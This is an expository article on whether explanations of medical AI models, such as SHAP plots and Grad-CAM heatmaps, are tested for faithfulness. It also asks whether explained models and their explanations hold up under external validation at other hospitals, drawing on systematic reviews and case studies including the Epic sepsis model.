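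Many papers still present agreement with doctors as their main evidence. For *HybridCATNet*, a 2026 pneumonia model, researchers compared 300 heatmaps with radiologists' annotations and reported that the heatmaps covered more than 70% of the infected area in 92.7% of cases. Clinicians rated the heatmaps 4.6 out of 5 for coherence. For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps and rated them 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility on average, though they noticed attention to image artefacts in nine. All 100 came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so the review couldn't show whether heatmaps for wrong answers were less plausible.

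In Chapagai and colleagues' data, the explanations mostly didn't describe the model correctly. At the training hospital, about 64% of the convolutional network's positive findings were false alarms. The researchers measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest, then tested whether this measure separated correct findings from false alarms. The AUROC was 0.484 for the convolutional network and 0.524 for the transformer, both close to chance. A false alarm happens when the model detects strong evidence for a disease that isn't there, and that evidence is usually in the chest too.

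A plausible heatmap is weak evidence that the model is right. It is also weak evidence that the heatmap accurately shows what the model relied on, since even an edge detector can produce a plausible picture of the lungs.

### When two methods disagree

If two methods explain the same prediction differently, their explanations can't both be complete accounts of what the model did. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, mostly in technology and finance, about how often this happens. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

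The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common. Suppose SHAP ranks lactate, age and blood pressure highest for a patient, in that order, while another method ranks lactate, sodium and age highest. Two of the three inputs match, so feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement also requires matching inputs to be in the same position. Only lactate is, so rank agreement is 1/3. If age raises the risk in one explanation and lowers it in the other, while lactate has the same sign in both, sign agreement is also 1/3.

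Krishna and colleagues used these measures to compare six explanation methods across eight models and four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

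Explanation methods also disagree on medical images. Chapagai and colleagues compared how strongly maps from Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME concentrated on the chest. LIME hides random parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.79, but LIME agreed poorly with both. For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately with each other, and Grad-CAM agreed less with either. There is no obvious rule for choosing between the methods, and going with the majority wouldn't be safe because two similar methods can make the same mistake. Methods can also disagree without either being wrong, as when versions of SHAP treat correlated inputs differently.

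Clinicians seem less worried by this than data scientists are. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them two real cases from a model that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates. Each case came with two explanations from different methods, each listing three main factors. In the first case, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, but the other method didn't list that sign. In the second case, both methods listed the triggering sign, but at different ranks.

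The disagreement did not greatly concern the participants as long as the prediction was accurate. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because it was the staff's job to find out what was wrong. Three said that different explanations could lead to the same decision, although three said that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

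This is a sensible way to treat an alarm that prompts staff to check on a patient, but it might be less sensible for a model that recommends a drug. Rahman and colleagues showed participants only correct predictions, so we can't learn from the interviews what clinicians would do with conflicting explanations of a wrong prediction. When participants preferred one explanation, it was often because it seemed plausible. A neonatal doctor chose the second method because "it fits with my ground truth", and 12 of the 14 participants said that agreement with their own thinking builds trust. The researchers used a similar standard, since they judged the explanations partly by the vital sign that triggered the alarm. That vital sign is a fact about the patient, and the model may have relied on something else.

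### Can explanations expose shortcuts?

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Ordinary testing often misses shortcuts because the test images usually contain the same false cues as the training images (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). One of the best arguments for explanations is that they can reveal shortcuts, and they have done so in at least one important case.

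Early in the pandemic, many papers reported models that could detect covid-19 on chest X-rays. The X-rays of people with covid-19 often came from one dataset and those of people without it from another, so a model could score well by recognising the dataset. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and colleagues suspected that the models relied on this shortcut. According to the Allen School (2021), their computer science school at the University of Washington, accuracy fell by half when they trained models in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals.

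They then used heatmaps to find out why. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the X-ray, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes how the researchers also used generative models to transform X-rays and edited some by hand. Editing strengthens the evidence because it shows whether changing a cue changes the prediction.

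The heatmaps helped, but the researchers already had good reason to suspect a shortcut, and the external test had shown that something was wrong. They also looked at a great many images. Some heatmaps highlighted medically relevant areas, and Janizek warned that a model might seem to behave well to someone who looked at only "a handful of x-rays".

The planted-cue study by Adebayo and colleagues tested what happens without that head start. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to decide whether a model was ready for use. The task was recognising dog breeds, not reading X-rays. Some of the models relied on a planted cue, and only some participants knew that this was possible. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for the faulty models were:

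| What participants saw | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but the median rating fell only from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. People who hadn't heard about the cues did not clearly reject the faulty models with any of the explanations. Those who had heard about them clearly rejected the models only with TCAV, which scores how much a model relies on concepts the user has named in advance. TCAV is therefore useful only for checking something the user already suspects.

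Some newer methods try to reduce the need for a lucky guess. SpRAy, for example, sorts the heatmaps of many images into groups, so that a group whose heatmaps highlight a corner marker can stand out. This could help with the problem Janizek described, though someone still has to recognise that a group is suspicious. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that experts otherwise have to review large sets of heatmaps by hand, and instead offers a program that makes edited X-rays for testing models.

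Checking explanations by eye works best for cues people can see, such as chest drains or pen marks on skin. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes models that also pick up the make of an MRI scanner, or traces of a patient's age, sex or race that aren't obvious to a human reader. If such a trace is spread across the lungs, a faithful heatmap will highlight the lungs, and a radiologist will probably think the model is using the right part of the image.

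## How often do papers test the explanations they publish?

Researchers can test an explanation on their own computers, without recruiting doctors, by deleting inputs or scrambling the model. Most medical papers that publish explanations don't seem to run even these tests. The evidence comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers search databases by fixed rules and record the same facts about every paper they find. Reviewers define "test" in very different ways, so their percentages can't be averaged.

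### Heart disease

Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed count in *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology*. They found 213 papers that applied explanation methods to heart data and recorded how the explanations in each paper were checked. Ninety-two papers (43%) reported no check. Another 79 compared the explanations only with earlier publications, 27 used quantitative measures, and 23 used expert assessments. Eight papers used more than one approach, so the numbers add up to more than 213.

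Comparing explanations with earlier publications is a weak check because, as Salih and colleagues warn, researchers may pick the findings that match and ignore the rest. Heart disease also has so many contributing factors that earlier studies can support two different explanations. Of the 121 papers with any kind of check, only one reported an explanation that contradicted what it was compared with. That paper used Grad-CAM on ECGs from people with congenital long QT syndrome, an inherited disorder of the heart's electrical rhythm. The heatmaps highlighted a part of the heartbeat that nobody had linked to the syndrome before, and the result counted as a discovery. The check can hardly fail if disagreement is treated as a new finding rather than as evidence against the explanation.

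Fewer than 27 of the 213 papers tested whether the explanation described the model, because some of the 27 quantitative checks measured something else. Two papers used Remove and Retrain, and another ran a sanity check on whether the explanation depended on the model, all of which are tests of faithfulness. But one team compared SHAP's ranking with the coefficients of a separate logistic regression model, which shows whether the two models rely on similar inputs, not whether SHAP described the first one correctly. Another compared heatmaps by eye with the part of the heart the model was supposed to find.

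The expert checks were often limited. Nearly half of the 23 papers didn't say how many experts took part, four used only one expert, and only three gave the experts' years of experience. In the largest panel, 13 medical experts with an average of 16 years' experience assessed SHAP explanations of a model for a disease that thickens the heart muscle. The explanations fully matched what the experts expected in 11 papers and partly matched in the other 12.

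Two years later, that review's lead author repeated the exercise for a narrower topic. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence For The Detection and Characterisation of Stage B Heart Failure* (Salih, Brady and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 papers on models that detect changes in the heart before a patient has symptoms. Ten of the papers did not check their explanations, seven compared them with the literature, and three used quantitative measures. One of these measures was a deletion test, which the explanations passed. None of the 20 papers relied on clinicians to assess the explanations. Twenty papers are too few to show whether practice is getting worse, but they show no sign that it has improved.

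### Cancer and dental imaging

In cancer imaging, about half of papers report some validation of their explanations. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies and found no validation in 178 of them (48%). Of the rest, 104 relied on experts or users, 74 on a mixture of methods, and only ten on quantitative metrics. The reviewers excluded papers that mentioned explainability only superficially, so the share without validation may well be higher across the field.

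*A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* describes a different review, in which Mohamed and colleagues found that 87% of 69 cancer studies lacked a rigorous assessment of their explanations. Much of the gap between 48% and 87% may come from the stricter standard, since a quick look by one radiologist could count as validation but not as rigorous assessment. The paper also states that 83% of the studies excluded clinicians and that 73% excluded them from designing the system. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a study that excluded clinicians altogether must also have excluded them from the design. Both suggest that most teams worked without clinicians, but the exact share is uncertain.

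For dental imaging, Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, counted several kinds of check separately. This shows how much the answer depends on the question. Of their 61 studies:

- 56 considered whether the explanation pointed to a sensible place in the mouth or jaw, mostly by eye.
- 28 had a clinician or other expert review the explanations.
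- 16 included a reader study.
- 6 formally compared the explanations with marked areas of disease or a similar reference.
- 1 measured clinicians' trust.
- None tested faithfulness.

The share of these papers that tested their explanations is 92% if any look at a heatmap counts as a test, and zero if only evidence about the model counts. The zero depends on a fairly strict definition. Eight papers made quantitative assessments, for example of how the highlighting was distributed, and two used ablation, which means removing something and measuring the effect. Al-Hammad and colleagues didn't count any of these as formal tests of faithfulness. They defined a reader study broadly, as any structured evaluation in which people assess cases or model outputs, so the 16 reader studies did not necessarily compare a prediction with and without its explanation.

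Some reviews can't show how common testing is because they select for it. For example, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes only studies in which clinicians evaluated the explanations.

### Models built on patient records

Papers that use tables of patient data, where SHAP is most popular, have received less scrutiny of this kind. Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024), in *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, reviewed 76 papers that used post hoc methods suitable for any type of model, 63 of which used SHAP. They did not count tests of faithfulness, but they did look for details that a reader would need to judge an explanation. Only one of the papers that used SHAP or LIME reported the settings the researchers had chosen. In LIME, for instance, researchers choose how much weight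 to give to patients who resemble the one whose prediction is being explained, and a different choice can produce a different explanation.

Six papers in the review explained a black box with a surrogate, a simpler, readable model trained to imitate it. This works only if the imitation is good. Researchers can easily check that by comparing the two models' predictions, but only one of the six papers did. Its surrogates captured 68% of the variation in one black box's predictions and 57% in another's, so they missed a substantial part of what the black boxes did.

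In another of the six papers, researchers imitated a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) with a single small tree. They concluded from the small tree that someone who fails to identify all three animals in a cognitive test has a 95% chance of developing dementia. They didn't report how well the tree matched the forest, so readers can't tell whether the forest would make the same prediction.

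Caterson and colleagues also found warning signs that researchers had overlooked. Some papers ranked inputs both by SHAP and by an older method that shuffles each input and measures the loss of accuracy. The two rankings often differed, but the papers offered little explanation. In another paper, researchers treated the similarity between SHAP and LIME explanations as evidence that they were stable. Caterson and colleagues point out that software often uses a version of LIME to calculate SHAP values, so some similarity is expected.

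Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, found explanations in 64 of 75 studies of models for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Most of the explanations ranked inputs across all patients rather than explaining the prediction for a particular patient. The review does not count how many teams tested their explanations, but it reports that few connected them to treatment decisions or to what clinicians did.

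Most kidney disease papers have no explanations to test. In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) found an explicit explanation method in only 16 of 169 studies. None of the 16 had comprehensively validated its explanations with clinicians. Two other studies compared their models' performance with clinicians' performance or expert judgement, but neither used an explanation method.

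Plausibility is an especially poor check in this field. In 122 of the 169 studies, the model detected kidney disease that patients already had, often from measurements that doctors use to diagnose it, such as blood creatinine. An explanation that ranks creatinine first will look right to any kidney specialist, but Suleiman and colleagues note that the model may just be reproducing the definition of the disease.

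### What the counts have in common

| Field | Papers covered | Number of studies | What the reviewers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (Salih and colleagues, 2024) | Search to August 2023 | 213 | Any check against literature, experts or a quantitative measure | 92 had none |
| Early heart failure (Salih and colleagues, 2026) | Search to March 2026 | 20 | Any check, in similar categories | 10 had none |
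| Cancer imaging (Fotopoulos and colleagues) | 2017–2024 | 371 | Any reported validation of explanations | 178 had none |
| Dental imaging (Al-Hammad and colleagues) | 2022–2026 | 61 | A formal test of faithfulness | None had one |
| Health records (Caterson and colleagues) | February 2017–June 2023 | 76 | Settings for SHAP or LIME | 1 reported them |
| Sepsis (Mazza and colleagues) | Search to April 2026 | 75 | Whether papers included explanations | 64 did; tests not counted |
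| Kidney disease (Suleiman and colleagues) | 2021–2026 | 169, of which 16 had explanations | Comprehensive validation by clinicians | None had it |

Although their definitions differed, all four reviews that looked for quantitative tests found them in only a small minority of papers. Researchers who did check an explanation usually compared it with earlier research or an expert's expectations. The heatmaps that resembled an edge detector's output showed that an explanation can pass that check without describing the model. Given these counts, readers should assume that nobody has tested whether a SHAP plot or heatmap in a medical paper is faithful to the model, unless the paper says otherwise. We can't tell from the counts how many of the untested explanations are wrong.

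### Why so few teams test

Explanations are much easier to produce than to evaluate. Free software packages can calculate SHAP values with a few lines of code, and Salih and colleagues partly attribute the popularity of SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM in cardiology to such packages. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Radiological Cardiovascular Imaging*, a review of 28 studies, suggests the same reason for the spread of heatmaps and similar methods. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* notes that evaluation by domain experts takes substantial resources, so researchers often use lay participants or overly simple tasks instead.

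Cost is a poor reason to skip tests that need only a computer. These tests are difficult partly because researchers have no standard measure. A team that wants to test its SHAP plots has to choose among deletion, retraining, scrambling and other methods, and then defend the choice. Comparing the top five inputs with published studies is easier to do and for a doctor to understand.

Researchers also have little to gain from testing their explanations. Hundreds of these papers were published without a test, and a bad result would undermine the claim that the model is transparent. Peer reviewers may ask for an explanation without asking for evidence that it is correct, although none of these literature reviews measured how often that happens. Fotopoulos and colleagues warn that explainability could become a "checkbox" feature, and ask whether developers are building explanations to help clinicians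 or to meet regulators' documentation requirements.

Other researchers usually can't run the missing tests, because most of the tests need the model. Only 65 of the 371 cancer-imaging papers shared their code, and Mazza and colleagues found that only a minority of sepsis papers provided code, a usable calculator or the model.

### Many papers from the same few datasets

With open datasets, researchers can write a typical paper explaining a model's predictions without collecting any data. Others can then reproduce the work and compare methods on the same patients. But open datasets also make it easy to produce many similar papers that add little evidence about patients.

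Of the 75 sepsis studies that Mazza and colleagues reviewed, 69 used MIMIC, a public collection of intensive-care records from a single hospital in Boston. At least 58 studies must have both used MIMIC and included explanations, since 64 of the 75 included them. The second most common source, eICU, covers many American hospitals and appeared in 26 studies, often as a test set for a model trained on MIMIC.

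In kidney research, 60 of the 169 studies used the same public dataset of only 400 cases, or a direct copy of it. Some reported accuracy at or near 100%. Suleiman and colleagues write that these papers are legitimate comparisons of methods, but that repeated success on the same records is not the same as success in new groups of patients. All 60 dealt with recognising existing disease, not predicting who would develop it later. The number of kidney papers of all kinds in the review rose from seven in 2021 to 50 in 2025. Growth alone doesn't show that papers are formulaic, since interest in medical AI rose everywhere, but new clinical questions don't as easily explain the repeated use of the same 400 cases.

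Few kidney papers used SHAP, so most of this repetition is unrelated to explanations. But of the seven papers the review lists as using SHAP, alone or with LIME, five explained models trained on the 400-case dataset.

This reuse makes checking explanations against the literature an even weaker test. Age and lactate are among the inputs that sepsis papers highlight most often. Suppose a new sepsis paper also ranks them among its most important inputs and notes that earlier studies found the same. If those studies also used MIMIC, the agreement may show only that similar algorithms found similar patterns in the same patients' records.

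## Do explained models and their explanations hold up in other hospitals?

A model trained on records from one Boston hospital learns partly how illness develops and partly how that hospital tests, treats and records its patients. The hospital-specific patterns may be useless elsewhere. Only external validation can measure how much of its accuracy the model keeps at other hospitals. SHAP plots can't measure this because they are calculated from the model's predictions, without using the patients' actual outcomes.

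### An external validation, step by step

*A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (Chunta, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually complete example. It describes an XGBoost model for people about to have a CT scan of the heart's arteries. The model estimates the chance that, within 90 days, they will have invasive angiography, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the arteries. People with a very high chance might do better to skip the scan. The team trained the model on 8,823 patients from Calgary and cut its inputs from 156 to 15.

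They then froze the model, including its 13.4% cutoff for referral, and applied it to 10,596 patients from Edmonton. Freezing is important because a team that adjusts its model to the new patients is no longer testing the model it built.

The model's AUROC was 0.698 in Calgary and 0.687 in Edmonton. It ranked patients only moderately well, but about equally well in both cities.

Researchers usually summarise calibration with two numbers. The calibration intercept is zero if the predicted risks are right on average and negative if they are too high. The calibration slope is 1 if they are spread out by the right amount, below 1 if they are too extreme, and above 1 if they are too close together. In Edmonton the intercept was −0.06 and the slope was 1.23, so the predicted risks were about right on average but slightly too close together.

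Edmonton was a fairly easy test of calibration because its rate of angiography was close to Calgary's (12.0% of patients, compared with 13.2%). In Ottawa, the third city in the study, the rate was only 3.0%. If the model's average prediction stayed near Calgary's rate, the model would overestimate the risk in Ottawa about fourfold. Chunta and colleagues write that any new hospital would need to recalibrate the model first.

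The last step is net benefit, which estimates whether acting on the predictions does more good than harm. For a cutoff *t*,

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t*/(1 − *t*)) / number of patients

Net benefit weights each unnecessary referral by *t*/(1 − *t*). When *t* is 13.4%, this weight is 0.155, so one correct referral offsets about 6.5 unnecessary ones. Of every 1,000 patients in Edmonton, about 120 had angiography. The model flagged about 72 of them, along with 294 patients who didn't have it. Its net benefit was therefore (72 − 294 × 0.155)/1,000, or 0.026. Referring everyone would have given −0.016, and referring no one always gives zero.

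The model held up well in a new city, but the cutoff doesn't suit the decision. An unnecessary invasive procedure is worse than an unnecessary scan, so Chunta and colleagues argue that only a predicted chance above about 50% would justify skipping the scan. Just three of the 10,596 patients had a predicted chance that high, so the model couldn't identify a group of patients who should skip the scan.

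### Time, place and population

In Edmonton, researchers tested a model in a new place. Researchers can also test a model on later patients from the same hospital, which is usually easier, or on a different kind of patient. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compares how a model of sudden loss of kidney function performed on later patients and at other health systems. For moderate or severe cases, the model's AUROC was 0.84 on other patients from the same health system and years, 0.81 on that system's later patients, and between 0.68 and 0.80 at five other health systems.

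A model's performance can change more between patient populations than between countries. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of prediction tools from Epic, which sells record software to many American hospitals. Epic's model of unplanned readmission had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.76 for general patients at three hospitals linked to Duke University, and 0.69 at a hospital in Switzerland. But its AUROC was 0.51, close to guessing, in a Duke study of 467 patients receiving antibiotics by injection or drip outside hospital.

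Some intensive-care researchers, including Nguyen and Mittal, train a model on one version of MIMIC and test it on another. But MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV come from the same Boston hospital and overlap from 2008 to 2012, so the test may include patients from the training data. Even outside those years, the two datasets reflect one hospital's habits of testing, treating and recording, and a model that has learned those habits can do well on both. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* describes the shared hospital as a "critical concern" and adds a test on 5,000 eICU patients from about 200 hospitals.

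Patients' data vary a lot between hospitals. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compares 48 measurements in MIMIC-IV, eICU and HiRID, a database from Bern, Switzerland. For each pair of databases, 18 to 29 of the measurements differed on every summary statistic the researchers checked. Even small differences can be statistically significant in databases this large, but the researchers describe many of these differences as large.

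### How often researchers do this, and what they find

Most models are not tested in other hospitals. *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (2025) estimates that researchers had published nearly 250,000 papers presenting new medical prediction models by 2024. The estimate comes from a random sample that included 109 papers on regression models from 1995 to 2020. Of these, 14 (12.8%) included an external validation and 31 (28%) reported calibration. Only 37 presented the final model, which other teams need in order to test it.

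Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, reviewed 152 machine-learning papers from 2018 and 2019 and found external validations in 19. They rated 148 of the 171 analyses they assessed (87%) at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the study may have distorted the reported accuracy. For 85 of the 152 models, the data included too few patients with the outcome for the number of inputs researchers had tried. Eight of the 19 external validations were also weak because they included fewer than 100 patients with the outcome.

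*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* gives the most detailed count for intensive care, covering 572 papers published before December 2023. Only 84 (14.7%) tested their models at a hospital that had not contributed training data, though the share rose from 7.1% of papers in 2018 to 23.9% in 2022. On average, AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital. It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of the studies and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The largest fall was 0.391, enough to take a model from 0.89 to about 0.50, which is no better than chance.

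These figures may overstate how well the models work in other hospitals. Of the 84 validated studies, 70 used MIMIC or eICU, and 36 used no other data, so the "new" hospitals were often the same from study to study. The review also measured only AUROC, which can miss a serious failure. In a 2019 sepsis competition it cites, AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but on a score that rewarded timely warnings, the predictions there were worse than making no predictions.

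External validation is still uncommon in papers that publish explanations. In Salih and colleagues' review of early heart failure, only four of the 20 studies tested their models on external data. A paper may also test a different model from the one it explains. *Explainable machine learning for predicting ICU mortality in myocardial infarction patients* trained a new model on eICU using only the eight inputs that SHAP ranked highest, then tested it on MIMIC-IV. This is a reasonable test of the smaller model, but it doesn't show how the original would perform.

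### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. The model was a form of logistic regression, much simpler than XGBoost, but Epic kept it proprietary. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 admissions and found an AUROC of 0.63. According to Patel and colleagues, it detected 33% of sepsis cases at the threshold the researchers used, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In a 2023 study of nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common. Patel and colleagues' combined estimate of the AUROC is 0.65, well below the company's range.

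One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model may partly have been detecting the doctor's suspicion. A SHAP plot that ranked antibiotics first would have looked sensible.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It is built from decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the original's from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version was better at every site and every threshold.

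This is a real improvement, but all four health systems had adjusted their models first, so it doesn't show that an unchanged model can move between hospitals. Even after these adjustments, the score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory in Georgia. Copying a threshold from one to the other could have caused far too many alerts or missed many cases. At the local thresholds, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis, so most alerts were still false. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still had the old one.

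### When every risk is twice too high

A model can rank patients well by risk, with a sensible explanation for each prediction, and still give every patient the wrong risk. Suppose a model gives half of its patients a 10% risk and the other half a 30% risk, and these risks are correct at the hospital where researchers trained it. A second hospital has the same mix of patients, but better care has halved the rate of the outcome in both groups, to 5% and 15%.

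| Predicted risk | Patients at each hospital | Outcomes at first hospital | Outcomes at second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 50 (10%) | 25 (5%) |
| 30% | 500 | 150 (30%) | 75 (15%) |
| **Average: 20%** | **1,000** | **200 (20%)** | **100 (10%)** |

Every predicted risk is now twice as high as it should be, but the AUROC hardly changes, from 0.66 to 0.64. The net benefit to patients changes much more. If both hospitals treat everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, it is 0.06 at the first and −0.03 at the second, which would do better to treat no one.

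The SHAP plots don't change at the second hospital. For a patient with a predicted risk of 30%, the plot might start at a baseline of 20% and add 7 points for lactate and 3 for age. A patient with the same measurements at the second hospital gets the same plot, although the real risk there is 15%. Using the second hospital's patients as the baseline wouldn't help, because their average prediction is also 20%.

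The simplest way to recalibrate the model is to shift every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale. Here, subtracting about 0.85 would change the two risks to 4.5% and 15.5%, which are close to the true values. In a SHAP plot on that scale, the baseline would drop by that amount but every bar would stay the same length, so a doctor who looked only at the bars couldn't tell the badly calibrated model from the corrected one.

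In *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026) retrained their model of death in intensive care on each of four databases. Its AUROC, measured on the last 48 hours of each stay, was between 0.955 and 0.986. The explanations passed all of the team's automatic checks, including one for agreement among three explanation methods. But the calibration slopes were between 2.78 and 3.53, far from the ideal value of 1, and the researchers warned that the model would need recalibration for each database before anyone used its probabilities.

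### What it would take to test an explanation elsewhere

If a model's SHAP ranking stays the same in an external validation, that is weaker evidence that the model works there than researchers sometimes suggest. When the model, the SHAP method and the reference patients are all unchanged, two patients with identical measurements must get identical SHAP values in any hospital. The averages used for the ranking can differ only because the hospitals have different patients.

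Suppose a model adds 10 points of risk for being on a ventilator, and 20% of the reference patients are on one. Patients on a ventilator get a SHAP value of +8 and everyone else gets −2. The average SHAP value, ignoring signs, is 3.2 points at a hospital where 20% of patients are on ventilators and 5 points at one where half are. Ventilation could therefore rank higher among the model's features at the second hospital, even though the model scores patients the same way at both. If the second hospital used its own patients as the reference, the value for a ventilated patient would also fall from +8 to +5. This is one reason *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* advises against using SHAP to compare individual patients across subgroups.

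A stable ranking therefore suggests that the two hospitals have similar patients, at least in the inputs the model uses. It can't show that those inputs predict the outcome equally well in both places. Even if being on a ventilator had no connection with the outcome at the second hospital, the frozen model would still add 10 points for it.

A better test would separate these possibilities:

1. Freeze the model, the version of SHAP, the scale and the reference patients, then calculate SHAP values at both hospitals.
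2. Compare the ranking of the inputs, whether high values raise or lower the prediction, and the shapes of the dependence curves.
3. Repeat the comparison on many random resamples of each hospital's patients, a method called bootstrapping, to see which differences could be due to chance.
4. Weight the second hospital's patients so that they resemble the first hospital's. Differences that then disappear came from the patient mix.
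5. Refit the model at the second hospital and compare its SHAP curves with the frozen model's, using the same reference patients. This step brings in local outcomes, so it can reveal inputs that predict differently there.

Step 5 needs a control, because refitting a model can change its explanation even when the hospital stays the same. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) fitted many models to resamples of the same data from the Framingham heart study. SHAP ranked the two blood pressure readings as the most important inputs in one model, but at the bottom in some of the others. If the explanations of two hospitals' refitted models disagree by no more than this, the disagreement is weak evidence of a difference between the hospitals.

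### What studies have found

None of the studies described here ran the whole test, but several ran parts of it. Of the four studies in Salih and colleagues' review that used external data, only one compared SHAP patterns between the two groups of patients, and it reported similar patterns. Chunta and colleagues also ran SHAP on their frozen model in both Calgary and Edmonton. Age, use of nitrates for chest pain, and low HDL cholesterol were the top three inputs in both cities. Chunta and colleagues gave no statistical measure of how closely the explanations agreed, and some agreement was inevitable because the model was the same.

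*A machine learning approach to predict treatment response in myofascial pain patients* describes its SHAP results for injections into a jaw muscle as "remarkably stable" in 639 patients from other centres. Mouth opening before treatment ranked as the most important predictor, as it had at the original centre. But in the same 639 patients, a score for how mouth problems affect daily life ranked second with XGBoost and fourth with a random forest, so part of the ranking depended on the algorithm.

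Other studies used bootstrapping or similar methods to check how stable their input rankings were, but without data from a new hospital. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* reports that the same five inputs stayed in the top five in at least 98 of 100 resamples, all drawn from the same 165 children in the training data. *A Multimodal and Explainable Machine Learning Approach to Diagnosing Multi-Class Ejection Fraction* (2026) used a test set instead and measured how often the same inputs appeared in the top ten. These checks show whether a ranking depends on a few unusual patients, but not whether it would change at a different hospital.

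*Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* goes a little further by leaving out one intensive-care unit at a time. For its most consistent model, the rankings of the top ten inputs had an average correlation of 0.91. The researchers concluded that their models weren't relying on quirks of particular units. The result supports that conclusion, but a quirk that all the units shared would also have produced consistent rankings.

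Song and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of six health systems and compared the explanations. Creatinine, age and body mass index were important everywhere, but many other inputs were important at only one or two sites. When the kidney blood tests were removed from the inputs, haemoglobin had opposite effects at two of the sites. The researchers traced this to higher recorded haemoglobin levels among the more serious cases at one site, though the paper is inconsistent about which site had which effect. Some of the other differences may be due to refitting the models rather than to the patients.

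The comparison did expose a problem with drug codes. The second most important input in the original model was a particular code for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. None of the other five health systems used that code, although their patients received the drug too. When the model was applied there, its inputs therefore didn't show that a patient was on vancomycin, and neither did its SHAP plot.

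Song and colleagues then used the importance ranking to select the 13 most important inputs, and measured how much these differed between the original health system and each of the others. Larger differences went with larger losses of AUROC, with a correlation of 0.95. Five external sites are very few for calculating a correlation, but it was also above 0.9 for 16 of the 18 further models they tried. A hospital could use a measure like this as an early warning that a model may perform worse there, before it has collected enough outcomes for a full validation.

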